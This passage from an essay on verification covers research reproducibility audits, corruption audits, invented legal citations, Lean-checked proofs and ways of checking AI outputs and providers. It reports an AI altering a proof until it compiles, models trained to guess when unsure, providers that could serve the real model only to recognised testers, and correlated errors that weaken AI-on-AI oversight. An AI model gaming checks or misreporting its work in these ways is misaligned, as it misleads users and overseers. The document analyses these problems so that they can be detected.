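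Notes also depend on the work of professional fact-checkers and journalists. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper on this dependence, cites research finding that at least 5% of English notes, and 7% of those that X displayed, linked to a professional fact-checker. The sources that the AI writers cite most also include Snopes, PolitiFact and the fact-checking service of the news agency AFP, along with news organisations such as Reuters and the BBC. If these organisations shrink, AI systems can still write as many notes, but they will have less original reporting to draw on.

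The loss for deterrence could be greater. Volunteers mostly respond to posts that are already spreading, whereas the Italian politicians changed their behaviour after an organisation reviewed their statements every week, including claims few people had noticed. Pagella Politica is effectively the only organisation that does this for middle-ranking politicians in Italy. It earns most of its income from international projects and selling its work to other companies, including Facebook.

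## Reproducibility audits: how much checking is enough and what being caught costs

Fear of exposure should restrain scientists more than it restrains an influencer on X, because scientists publish under their own names and their jobs and grants depend on colleagues who object to falsehoods. But those colleagues seldom check. According to *Replication games* (2023), fewer than 1% of the papers in the top 50 economics journals between 2010 and 2020 repeated earlier work in any form, and most journals won't publish such a check unless it refutes an important paper. Peer reviewers rarely check either. *Position* (2026) looks at 48 reviews of 16 papers submitted with code. Only two reviewers mentioned the code, both just to say they appreciated the effort.

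### Reproduction, replication and forensic checks

In 2012, five researchers reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. One of their experiments used mileage figures that customers had given a car insurer. A sceptical reader could test such a paper in several ways.

She could repeat the authors' calculations on their data, which is called *reproduction*. If this fails, either the published numbers don't follow from the data or the authors haven't supplied enough for anyone to tell. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) lists coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record-keeping among the causes, and notes that many are unintentional. If the reproduction succeeds, she still doesn't know where the data came from. Repeating a calculation on invented data gives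 the same answer every time, just as everyone who rebuilt OpenSSL from the flawed source code would have reproduced the Heartbleed bug.

She could also try a different but reasonable calculation on the same data, to see whether the result is *robust*.

In a *replication*, she would ask the same question with new data, for example by giving forms to new people. A failed replication is harder to interpret. Tyner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that the original finding may be wrong, the replication may have missed a real effect, or the two studies may differ in a way nobody thought important.

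*Forensic checking* looks for signs that somebody invented or altered the data. The signing paper shows how much more it can settle than replication. In 2020 the paper's own authors reported that they could not replicate the effect and published the insurance data, but the paper stayed in the journal. In August 2021 Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, examined those data with the help of anonymous researchers. Real drivers' mileages bunch around a typical distance, with a few people driving very far. The mileages in the data were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000, with none above that. The journal retracted the paper the next month, nine years after publishing it.

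A failed replication is weak evidence of fraud by itself. Suppose one paper in 50 is fabricated, every fabricated paper fails to replicate, and half of the honest ones fail too. Of 1,000 papers, 20 fabricated and 490 honest ones would fail, so only about 4% of the failed papers would be fabricated. Colleagues who assume an honest mistake would nearly always be right, so a fabricator can escape suspicion.

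Reproductions can be just as ambiguous. If 30 participants are missing from a dataset, a programming error may have dropped them, or the author may have deleted them because they spoiled the result, and the file looks the same either way. The evidence that would distinguish the two is usually in earlier versions of the file, emails and lab records, which the author's employer can demand but an outside checker can't.

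### What the mass checks found

The projects below mostly measure how often ordinary research fails a check. None of them set out to catch fraud.

| Project | Papers checked | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Replication, psychology, papers from 2024–25 | 64 | 58% fully reproducible from the final data, 28% from the raw data |
| Institute for Replication, economics and political science, 2022–23 | 110 | 85% reproducible; 72% of significant estimates survived reanalysis |
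| SCORE reproductions, social sciences, 2009–18 | 143 | 54% precisely reproducible, 74% at least approximately |
| SCORE robustness tests, same period | 100 | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion |
| SCORE replications, same period | 164 | 49% replicated |

The Institute for Replication, a non-profit that organises teams of researchers to check published papers, most recently covered the journal *Psychological Science*. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) attributes the gap between 58% and 28% to the steps before the final analysis, such as cleaning the data and excluding participants. Fewer than half of the articles came with complete raw data. The teams found errors in about 63% of articles. Most errors were minor, but roughly a quarter of all the articles had at least one problem that could affect the results.

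Some teams also found files that seemed to have changed after publication. Most authors had stored the files on a website where they could keep editing them, so a checker couldn't be sure of testing the version used for the paper. If each journal article included a hash of its files, checkers could detect any later change.

Teams in the economics and political science project usually chose a paper from a shortlist of about five. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) warns that its results are probably an upper bound. All 12 journals require authors to share data and code, and most employ an editor to enforce the rule. Even so, an earlier version of the paper reported coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024).

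More experienced teams found that fewer results held up, which suggests that less experienced teams missed problems. But only three papers lost all their significant results.

SCORE began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and grew to 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). For the reproductions, they looked for the data behind 600 papers but could get it from the authors in only 24% of cases. When authors had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately, with the main figures within 15% of the published ones. When the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, 38% did. For most of the 600 papers, then, the first premise fails because there is nothing to check.

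The replication results are less conclusive than the 49% success rate suggests. That rate counts a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect (one that chance alone would seldom produce) in the same direction as the original. Tyner and colleagues also tried 12 other measures, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a verdict.

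The effect sizes are more informative. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the typical effect was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. That is a large drop, even though some shrinkage is inevitable when checkers select only positive findings.

These results are somewhat better than those of the project that made replication famous. In the early 2010s, Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results 39% of the time (The New York Times, 2026). They published their findings in 2015 as the Open Science Collaboration. SCORE used a broader sample and different methods, so the difference doesn't show that psychology has improved.

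### Checking every paper before publication

The American Economic Association, which publishes several leading economics journals, has had authors' code rerun since 2019. The procedure is simple:

1. The journal accepts a paper on condition that it passes the check.
2. The authors send in their data, code and instructions.
3. A student in a lab run by the association's data editor, Lars Vilhuber, runs the code and compares the output with the paper.
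4. The lab sends the authors a report on what they need to fix, and they resubmit. Most papers take no more than two rounds.

The AEA Data Editor counts about 2,791 manuscripts and 4,470 reports so far, and the lab handles about 400 articles a year. Undergraduates do nearly all of this work after around 20 hours of training. Two years after the checks began, Vilhuber and his co-authors described the programme as the largest at any journal or learned society, with more than 1,000 articles verified.

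The rule also changes what authors do. In the 12 journals that the Institute for Replication studied, the share of papers with data and code rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% in 2021–23. Where a journal appointed a data editor, much of the improvement came within a year.

In terms of the exposure formula, every paper is checked before the author gains anything from it. This is ideal for honest mistakes, which the author can quietly fix. It does much less against fabrication, because the student tests whether the code produces the tables, and a careful faker will make sure it does.

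With AI systems, this kind of check can take much less work. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) built an AI-assisted workflow that fetches a paper's files, runs the code and compares the output with the published tables. They applied it to a sample of 384 political science studies. But rerunning the code doesn't show whether the survey behind the data took place.

### Auditing a few papers closely

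The alternative is to choose a few published papers at random and examine them thoroughly, including the raw data and the records of how it was collected. This takes a lot of time. The Institute for Replication's teams worked an average of 13 days on each economics or political science paper, mostly without looking for fraud. At that rate, checking all 400 papers that Vilhuber's lab handles in a year would take 5,200 team-days, while checking a 5% sample would take 260.

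A 5% sample gives a faker rather good odds. If auditors choose each paper independently with probability *a*, the chance that they choose at least one of an author's *k* fabricated papers is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

For three papers and a 5% audit rate, that is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

| Fabricated papers | Chance of an audit at 5% | Chance of an audit at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% |
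| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 30 | 79% | 99.9% |

Random audits are therefore likely to catch people who fabricate throughout their careers, but they will probably miss someone who does it a few times to get a job. Auditors also have to recognise the fabrication when they check a paper. If they do so only half the time, the chance of catching someone with three fabricated papers falls to about 7%.

If the audits never miss but come only after the author has had the full benefit of the three papers, the break-even formula implies that his loss from exposure must be more than seven times his gain. If auditors examined only 1% of papers, the loss would have to be about 34 times his gain.

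Dismissal may be far too weak a penalty to deter a researcher from fabricating papers. If he would never have had the job without them, losing it only ends the benefit, and he keeps the salary he has already drawn. Audits would need to come sooner, or the punishment would have to take something he could not have gained by cheating, such as his freedom or his savings.

### Village roads in Indonesia

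The best field evidence on random audits comes from public spending. On Java, 608 villages were surfacing dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel in 2003 and 2004, typically with grants of about $8,800. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) randomly selected some of these villages and told them before work began that government auditors would inspect their project. The chance of an audit in the other villages stayed at about 4%.

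Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. His own engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used. They also surveyed local prices, asked villagers what they had earned, and compared the estimated total cost with the village's accounts.

Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% cut the share of spending that went missing by eight percentage points. Almost 20% still went missing in the audited villages, so even a guaranteed audit prevented less than a third of the losses.

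The auditors' reports suggest why. They found problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, which look suspicious but don't prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted anyway. The main threat was embarrassment, because the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. That threat worked best on village heads who faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending to about 6% in those heads' villages.

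Some officials seem to have switched to a form of favouritism that the auditors did not examine. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages. Olken finds more support for nepotism than for the innocent explanation that relatives work harder.

He also tested whether ordinary villagers could do the auditors' job. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but overall missing spending barely changed. Villagers reduced theft from their own wages but did little about theft of materials, where each could leave the effort to someone else, as the volunteer's dilemma predicts.

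### Mayors in Brazil

Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery since 2003. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spend one to two weeks examining accounts, visiting building sites and checking that services exist. The chance of selection averaged 1.3% per lottery, but the lotteries were frequent enough that the chance over a mayor's term was between 8.6% and 26.4%, depending on the state.

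Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found about 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those being audited for the first time. This probably understates the programme's effect, because both groups faced the same chance of a future audit. The 8% measures only the extra caution that comes from having already been audited.

Caution also spread to neighbouring municipalities. In places with local radio or newspapers, corruption fell by 7.5% for each additional neighbour audited. When police arrested the mayor of Satubinha after an audit, a local political blogger reported that the mayor of a nearby town had left in a small plane. In Italy, by contrast, politicians did not become more careful when Pagella Politica caught a colleague. The most likely reason is that a fact-check, unlike an audit, can't lead to prison.

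Avis and colleagues found that an audit raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20%. In their model, fear of legal action accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption, and elections account for much less. The exact share depends on the model's assumptions, but the fear was reasonable, since the number of mayors convicted of misconduct rose from fewer than 50 in 2004 to more than 400 in 2009.

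The same audits did less to restrain the officials who work under the mayors. Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that, in the short run, the audits improved only management practices, and only in very corrupt municipalities. These officials could in theory face severe penalties too, so a harsh law does not guarantee deterrence.

Audits can discourage openness. In Chile, auditors ran more than twice as many checks on public auctions as on comparable directly awarded contracts, and found twice as many infractions. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) show in *Distortion by Audit* that public bodies responded to audits by holding fewer auctions.

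If auditors only examine papers that come with data and code, researchers with something to hide could also be tempted to share nothing to avoid an audit. The economics journals prevent this by refusing to publish papers without the files unless the author has a valid reason for withholding them, much as Chrome rejects certificates that aren't in the logs.

### What exposure costs the scientist and the critic

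Exposure can end a scientist's career, but it may take many years. In June 2023 Data Colada published evidence of tampering in four papers co-written by Francesca Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School. One was the signing paper, though the evidence concerned a different experiment in it, not the insurance study. Gino denied falsifying data, and in August she sued Harvard and the three bloggers for at least $25 million. A judge dismissed the defamation claims in September 2024, and Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025, 13 years after the signing paper came out.

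The critics suffered too. They spent more than a year as defendants, and supporters raised over $300,000 towards their legal costs. In the inspection game, a checker who is right is assumed to be rewarded. But someone deciding whether to publish evidence of fraud may reasonably expect a lawsuit instead, and a junior researcher without famous supporters may keep quiet.

Most failed checks have less dramatic consequences. FORRT's *Making Replications Count*, a British-funded project, starts from the observation that replications "often go unnoticed". Its browser extension displays known replications and retractions beside a paper in search results, so people about to cite the paper can see them. The project is also studying whether a failed replication changes how often others cite the original. If citations barely change, an author whose work fails to replicate loses little.

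There is a good case that a few investigators have changed science. Three bloggers and some anonymous helpers exposed data that the journal, its reviewers and its readers had accepted for years. Over roughly the same period, sharing data became normal in leading economics and political science journals. About three-quarters of the recent *Psychological Science* articles included a *preregistered* study, for which the researchers had recorded their plans in advance. Large replication projects and journal editors pushed for the same reforms, so the investigators were not solely responsible.

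Some of the change is also superficial. Brodeur and colleagues' teams examined 50 preregistered articles and found that 42 departed from their plans, and 17 of those 42 disclosed none of the departures.

The argument that fraud is still a good bet is that few papers are checked closely, honest work fails to replicate often enough to give fakers cover, and a faker may benefit for a decade before anyone looks. For a researcher who needs only two or three good results, this argument seems to me stronger than the opposing one.

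Sharing data makes fabrication easier to catch over time, because the files stay available to anyone with better tools or a new suspicion. The signing paper's insurance data became public in 2020, and critics had exposed it by the following summer.

### Who pays for the checking

Researchers build careers on new findings, so few have reason to spend months checking someone else's old ones. The philosopher Felipe Romero has argued for a division of labour in which dedicated researchers do the replications. That would solve the motive problem, as a salaried verification desk does at a newspaper, but somebody would have to fund it.

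Volunteers with a small incentive are a cheaper option. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) proposes that journals accept outsiders' reports on whether a published paper's code works, and award a badge to papers that pass. The paper predicts that some people will submit fabricated reports and that "verification mills" will appear, so editors would have to check the verifiers' work.

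Public funders have been slow to support replication. The Dutch Research Council became the first national funder to offer replication grants only about ten years ago, according to *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). SCORE depended on funding from a military research agency, and its main results are now out. The American Economic Association pays the students who rerun its authors' code, and Cornell University provides the computing time. Vilhuber expects the association to cut his budget in the coming years.

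## AI outputs: when each person gets a different answer

Everyone who downloads the insurance data from the signing paper gets the same file, so the bloggers who exposed the data did so for every reader. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, and usually nobody else sees it. If it wrongly tells a woman that she can take two medicines together, she has no original to compare the answer with, because the text did not exist until she asked. Another user checking the answer to a different question doesn't directly help her.

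An answer that only one person reads is the worst case for the exposure formula, but the error behind it may be much easier to catch. If 10,000 people ask about the same two medicines and all get the same bad advice, a few of them will probably check it. Their findings can help the others if the company fixes the model or people learn not to trust it about medicines. Both take time, and neither helps anyone who has already followed the advice.

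Many users tend to get the same error when it comes from something they share, such as the model's training data, a website it searches, or instructions that the company adds to every conversation. Other errors depend on details that only one user typed. Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. If an error appears in one answer in 100, a tester would have to think of the question and then ask it about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error.

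A model has no money or career to lose, so deterrence has to work on a person or a company, such as the developer or someone who passes off the model's output as their own work. Most errors in that output are accidents, so fear of exposure can at most make people test more carefully.

### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematics is the easiest case. Lean is a computer language for stating theorems and writing their proofs. A fairly small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the rules, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Once the file is public, anyone can run the same check.

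On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later. The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row, the *determinant* is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. The *permanent* uses a plus sign instead, so it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For larger tables, the determinant stays fairly easy to compute, while the work for the permanent grows very rapidly. According to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026), for a table with 30 rows and 30 columns, the determinant takes roughly 810,000 operations and a standard method for the permanent takes about 970 billion.

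Valiant conjectured that no shortcut exists using only additions and multiplications. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives Anthropic's result that, for a table with *n* rows, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some positive constant *c*. That eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*, even *n*¹⁰⁰. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

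Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's paper came with about 440,000 lines, the Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*. Nobody has to read all this code to know that the steps are valid. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that Lean certifies the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

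### Whether Lean checked the right statement

The kernel can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

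That slip is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. In Valiant's conjecture, for example, a computation may reuse its intermediate results any number of times. If the Lean definition had forbidden this, the file would prove a weaker theorem, and the kernel would still accept it. A careful reader would also check which number systems the statement covers. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Mathematicians need a different polynomial to separate VP from VNP there.

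Somebody therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and compare them with the conjecture. Computational Complexity takes only a few paragraphs to define everything the conjecture mentions, so this should be far less work than reading 73,000 lines. Naru News reported on 25 November, two days after the release, that only AI systems had made the comparison so far. Conditions are about as favourable as they get for a small minority of checkers, because everyone would be reading the same file and a handful of people who know both Lean and complexity theory could check it for them all.

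Some theorems need much more reading. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result in algebra with a famously long proof. According to Xena, its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the author had not yet met anybody who claimed to have carefully checked the part that defines the sporadic groups.

A paper's Lean file may not cover its main result, so this is also worth checking. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 45% came with some Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and in around 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the main theorem. For example, the paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem open since 1960, comes with Lean code for a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who assumes that a Lean file proves the headline result would be wrong about one time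 in eight.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until it compiles, so the Lean file doesn't guarantee that the written argument works. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof, but less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. A valid Lean proof of the right statement settles that, even if it differs from the written one.

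In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority", since he has not studied the proofs himself. Nearly everyone relies on authority in this way, as Putnam relied on experts to identify gold. People can at least test this authority by running the check again, though the largest proofs require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores.

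### When the proof checker is wrong

Lean's kernel is software too, and in July 2026 it accepted a false proof. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI help, that exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), the developers had a fix ready within an hour.

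The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Paulson (2026) writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case in which an independent checker has caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. In light of this failure, he compares keeping proofs in a form that others can recheck to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that it has broken down too.

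De Moura replies that two unrelated bugs were involved. Nanoda's author had already fixed the one in Nanoda, and only a week-old copy accepted the proof. I find this a fairly convincing defence of independent checkers, provided people keep them up to date. But a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. So Paulson is right that adding checkers doesn't automatically add protection.

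Lean's developers have since tried to keep its checkers from all failing in the same way. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes four extra checkers and a command that runs them all. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent. A version in another language, con-ron, guards against faults in the software that con-leche runs on. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people rushed to recheck it with con-leche, as the checker's creator recalls. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 Lean checkers so far.

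The same approach is spreading from mathematics to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Such a proof covers only the properties somebody wrote down, so people still have to decide whether those are the ones that matter.

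### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

Some AI findings outside mathematics are nearly as easy to check. In 2000 NIST published a set of *elliptic curves*, mathematical objects that computers use for signatures and encryption. Each curve depends on a *seed*, a 20-byte number that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found curves with a weakness only it knew about.

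In October 2026, a team at Anthropic used Claude to find that the seeds for the ECDSA curves came from a standard random number generator started from the computer's clock. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available explanation before then was that Jerry Solinas, who worked at the NSA, had hashed a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the wording.

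Valsorda (2026) explains the method in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The program generates random bytes from the time in seconds and tries each group of 20 as a seed until one gives a suitable curve. Starting from 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997 (UTC), for example, the 1,842nd group is the published seed of P-256, one of the best-known curves. Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, so he had good reason to check it before paying. He wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds.

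The match can't be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and the longest search tried 7,026 groups, which makes roughly 4 × 10¹¹ candidates. A 20-byte number has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values, so a seed made in some other way would have had about three chances in 10³⁷ of being among the candidates. Anyone can repeat the calculation without trusting Anthropic, Claude or Valsorda.

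The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. To allow for this, Valsorda supposes that the agency could choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, which gives about 2³⁰ options. The best-known theory of how the agency might have rigged the curves requires about 2⁷⁰ options, so he considers it ruled out.

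The result changed little in practice, because most specialists already trusted the curves. But Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, says the doubt had chipped away at trust. (She works for the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, which received the $36,864 bounty.) One outsider's afternoon of programming helped settle the question for everyone, because the answer was the same for everyone and took far less effort to check than to find.

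### Invented cases in court

A lawyer's conversation with a chatbot is private, but the brief he files is public. His opponent is paid to find faults in it, and the judge can look up every case it cites and punish him immediately. All five premises seem to hold here, so courts are a good test of whether the argument works for AI output.

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers had searched for the decisions and could not find them. The case was reported worldwide, so few lawyers should have repeated the mistake if exposure deterred them.

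Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI systems. It held more than 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 500 by early November. Part of that growth must come from wider use of AI and from closer checking by judges and opponents, and the database can't show what share of briefs contain invented cases. But there was no sign in 2025 that the absolute number was falling.

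In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, concluded that fines and embarrassment were not working, because there were already so many cases to cite. She removed three lawyers from the case before her and referred them to the state bar.

The weak point is probably the lawyer's belief that the citations are real. Suppose checking them would take an hour that he could otherwise bill at $300. If he thinks there is a 1% chance of an invented case and expects a $5,000 fine, skipping the check costs him only $50 on average. If he instead risks losing $500,000 in future income, skipping it costs him $5,000 on average, so he should check. But if he has never considered that a chatbot might invent a case, he puts the chance at zero, and no penalty is large enough to make him check.

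Exposing a court case invented by an AI corrects the error and protects the people in the courtroom, because the invented case rarely decides the outcome once the other side has tried to look it up. This correction works less well when the opponent has no lawyer or when a tired judge copies from the brief.

### Everyday answers

For most questions that people ask a chatbot, there is no opponent to challenge the answer and no judge to evaluate it. The danger then depends on how often the model guesses when it lacks the information to answer, and how often the user checks other sources.

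OpenAI researchers argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests encourage guessing. When a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can't lower the score, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. If the test deducted *k* points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded *k* / (1 + *k*), which is 75% for a three-point penalty.

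OpenAI illustrated the point with two of its own 2025 models on a set of short factual questions. The first answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The second answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Judged by accuracy alone, the first looks better, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The argument about scoring applies to any model.

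Organised testers can catch errors that individual users miss. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from four popular AI assistants to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

Ordinary users check much less. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in 1% of visits to results pages that had one. Some may have checked elsewhere, and some who clicked were probably just curious.

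As a rough illustration, suppose 1% of readers check an answer, they always spot an error, and one in ten of those who find one reports it. Each reader then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a mistake, so a mistake that 10,000 people receive will almost certainly reach the company, while one that only 100 people receive probably won't. Because mostly common errors get fixed, a growing share of those left as models improve will be mistakes that hardly anyone else sees, such as one about a person's own contract or symptoms.

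### Whether the provider serves the model it advertises

Someone who tests a model and publishes the results helps other users only if they get the same model, and they may not. Many companies run openly published models for paying customers, and a company can save money by quietly serving a smaller or compressed version. Users may not notice because they see only the text, which usually looks fine.

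*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether a company's service is running the published version of a model. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a copy of the published model on her own machine, then tests whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. Of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from the published version. A difference isn't necessarily fraud, since a company may compress a model for speed or set it up incorrectly.

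This requires a copy of the model to compare with, so it can't establish whether a closed model matches its description. A provider might also recognise the test prompts and answer only those with the real model, a split view in which the tester takes the monitor's place. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that tests based on text alone are unreliable when the provider substitutes a lightly compressed model or swaps models for only some requests.

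A developer can digitally sign the file that contains a model, which lets people who download it check that nobody has altered it since. But the signature doesn't help people who use a model over the internet check what the company is running on its computers.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses an idea from certificate transparency. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, and Apple publishes a record of its servers' software in a public log. Each server's hardware produces a signed statement of what it is running, and the phone refuses to send data if that software isn't in the log. Researchers can download and inspect the logged software, knowing that the same software handles other people's requests. They still have to trust the hardware, which Apple designs.

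| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical test of answers | A steady difference from a model that the tester also has | Closed models; occasional swaps; special treatment of testers |
| Signed model file | An altered or counterfeit download | Whatever a remote server runs |
| Public log with signed statements from hardware | A server running software that isn't on record | Flaws in the recorded software, and false answers |

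Even the best of these methods only ensures that everyone gets the same system. The woman with the two medicines could be talking to exactly the advertised model and still get bad advice.

### AI systems as checkers

AI can also do the checking. The inspection game implies that people fake less when checking takes less effort, and an AI system can look up a claim in seconds with little human effort. AI systems already write corrections on X and find bugs in open-source code. If a second system checked every answer before the user saw it, she would no longer depend on a minority of other people to check.

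This works only if the second system doesn't make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a four-choice question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, but large and accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies built them.

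*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models get better, and that a model grading other models tends to favour those that resemble it. Both findings weigh against using the strongest models to check each other.

Adding AI checkers helps much less when they miss the same errors. If three checkers each miss 20% of false answers and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.8% (0.2³). Now suppose that 10% of false answers get past every model, perhaps because the same wrong claim is all over the internet, and that the rest of the misses are independent. Each checker still misses 20% overall, but all three together miss about 10.1%, over twelve times as many, and adding more checkers could not bring that figure below 10%.

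Different AI models may produce similar work even when it is correct. Aaronson, who stresses how little he has understood so far, thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs of VP ≠ VNP use similar techniques, though 新智元 says the approaches differ. Similarity hardly matters for a proof, because the kernel that checks it isn't prone to the same errors as the models.

That suggests a second model is more useful for checking outside evidence than for giving an opinion. It can search the court's own records for a cited case, or rerun the program behind a set of seeds, to get evidence that neither model produced. If the case isn't in the records, it doesn't matter that both models generated the same citation.

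## AI companies' claims: a few checkers who need permission

A judge can look up a cited case without the lawyer's permission. But much of the evidence needed to check an AI company's claims about its own models is on the company's computers, so how many people can check a claim depends on what kind of claim it is.

| What the company claims | Who can check it | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
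| A released model's score on a public test | Anyone who pays for access | The questions and the company's test setup |
| The results of safety tests | Evaluators the company chooses | The model, often before release, plus tools and time |
| How it guards and monitors its own systems | People the company lets inside | Internal records, and staff who will explain them |

### Rerunning benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To rerun one, a tester buys access to the model as any customer would, gives it the same questions and compares its score with the company's figure. Epoch AI, a research group, and Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, do this for many leading models and publish the results. ARC Prize, a non-profit, keeps some of its puzzles secret so that developers can't train on them, and verifies scores itself.

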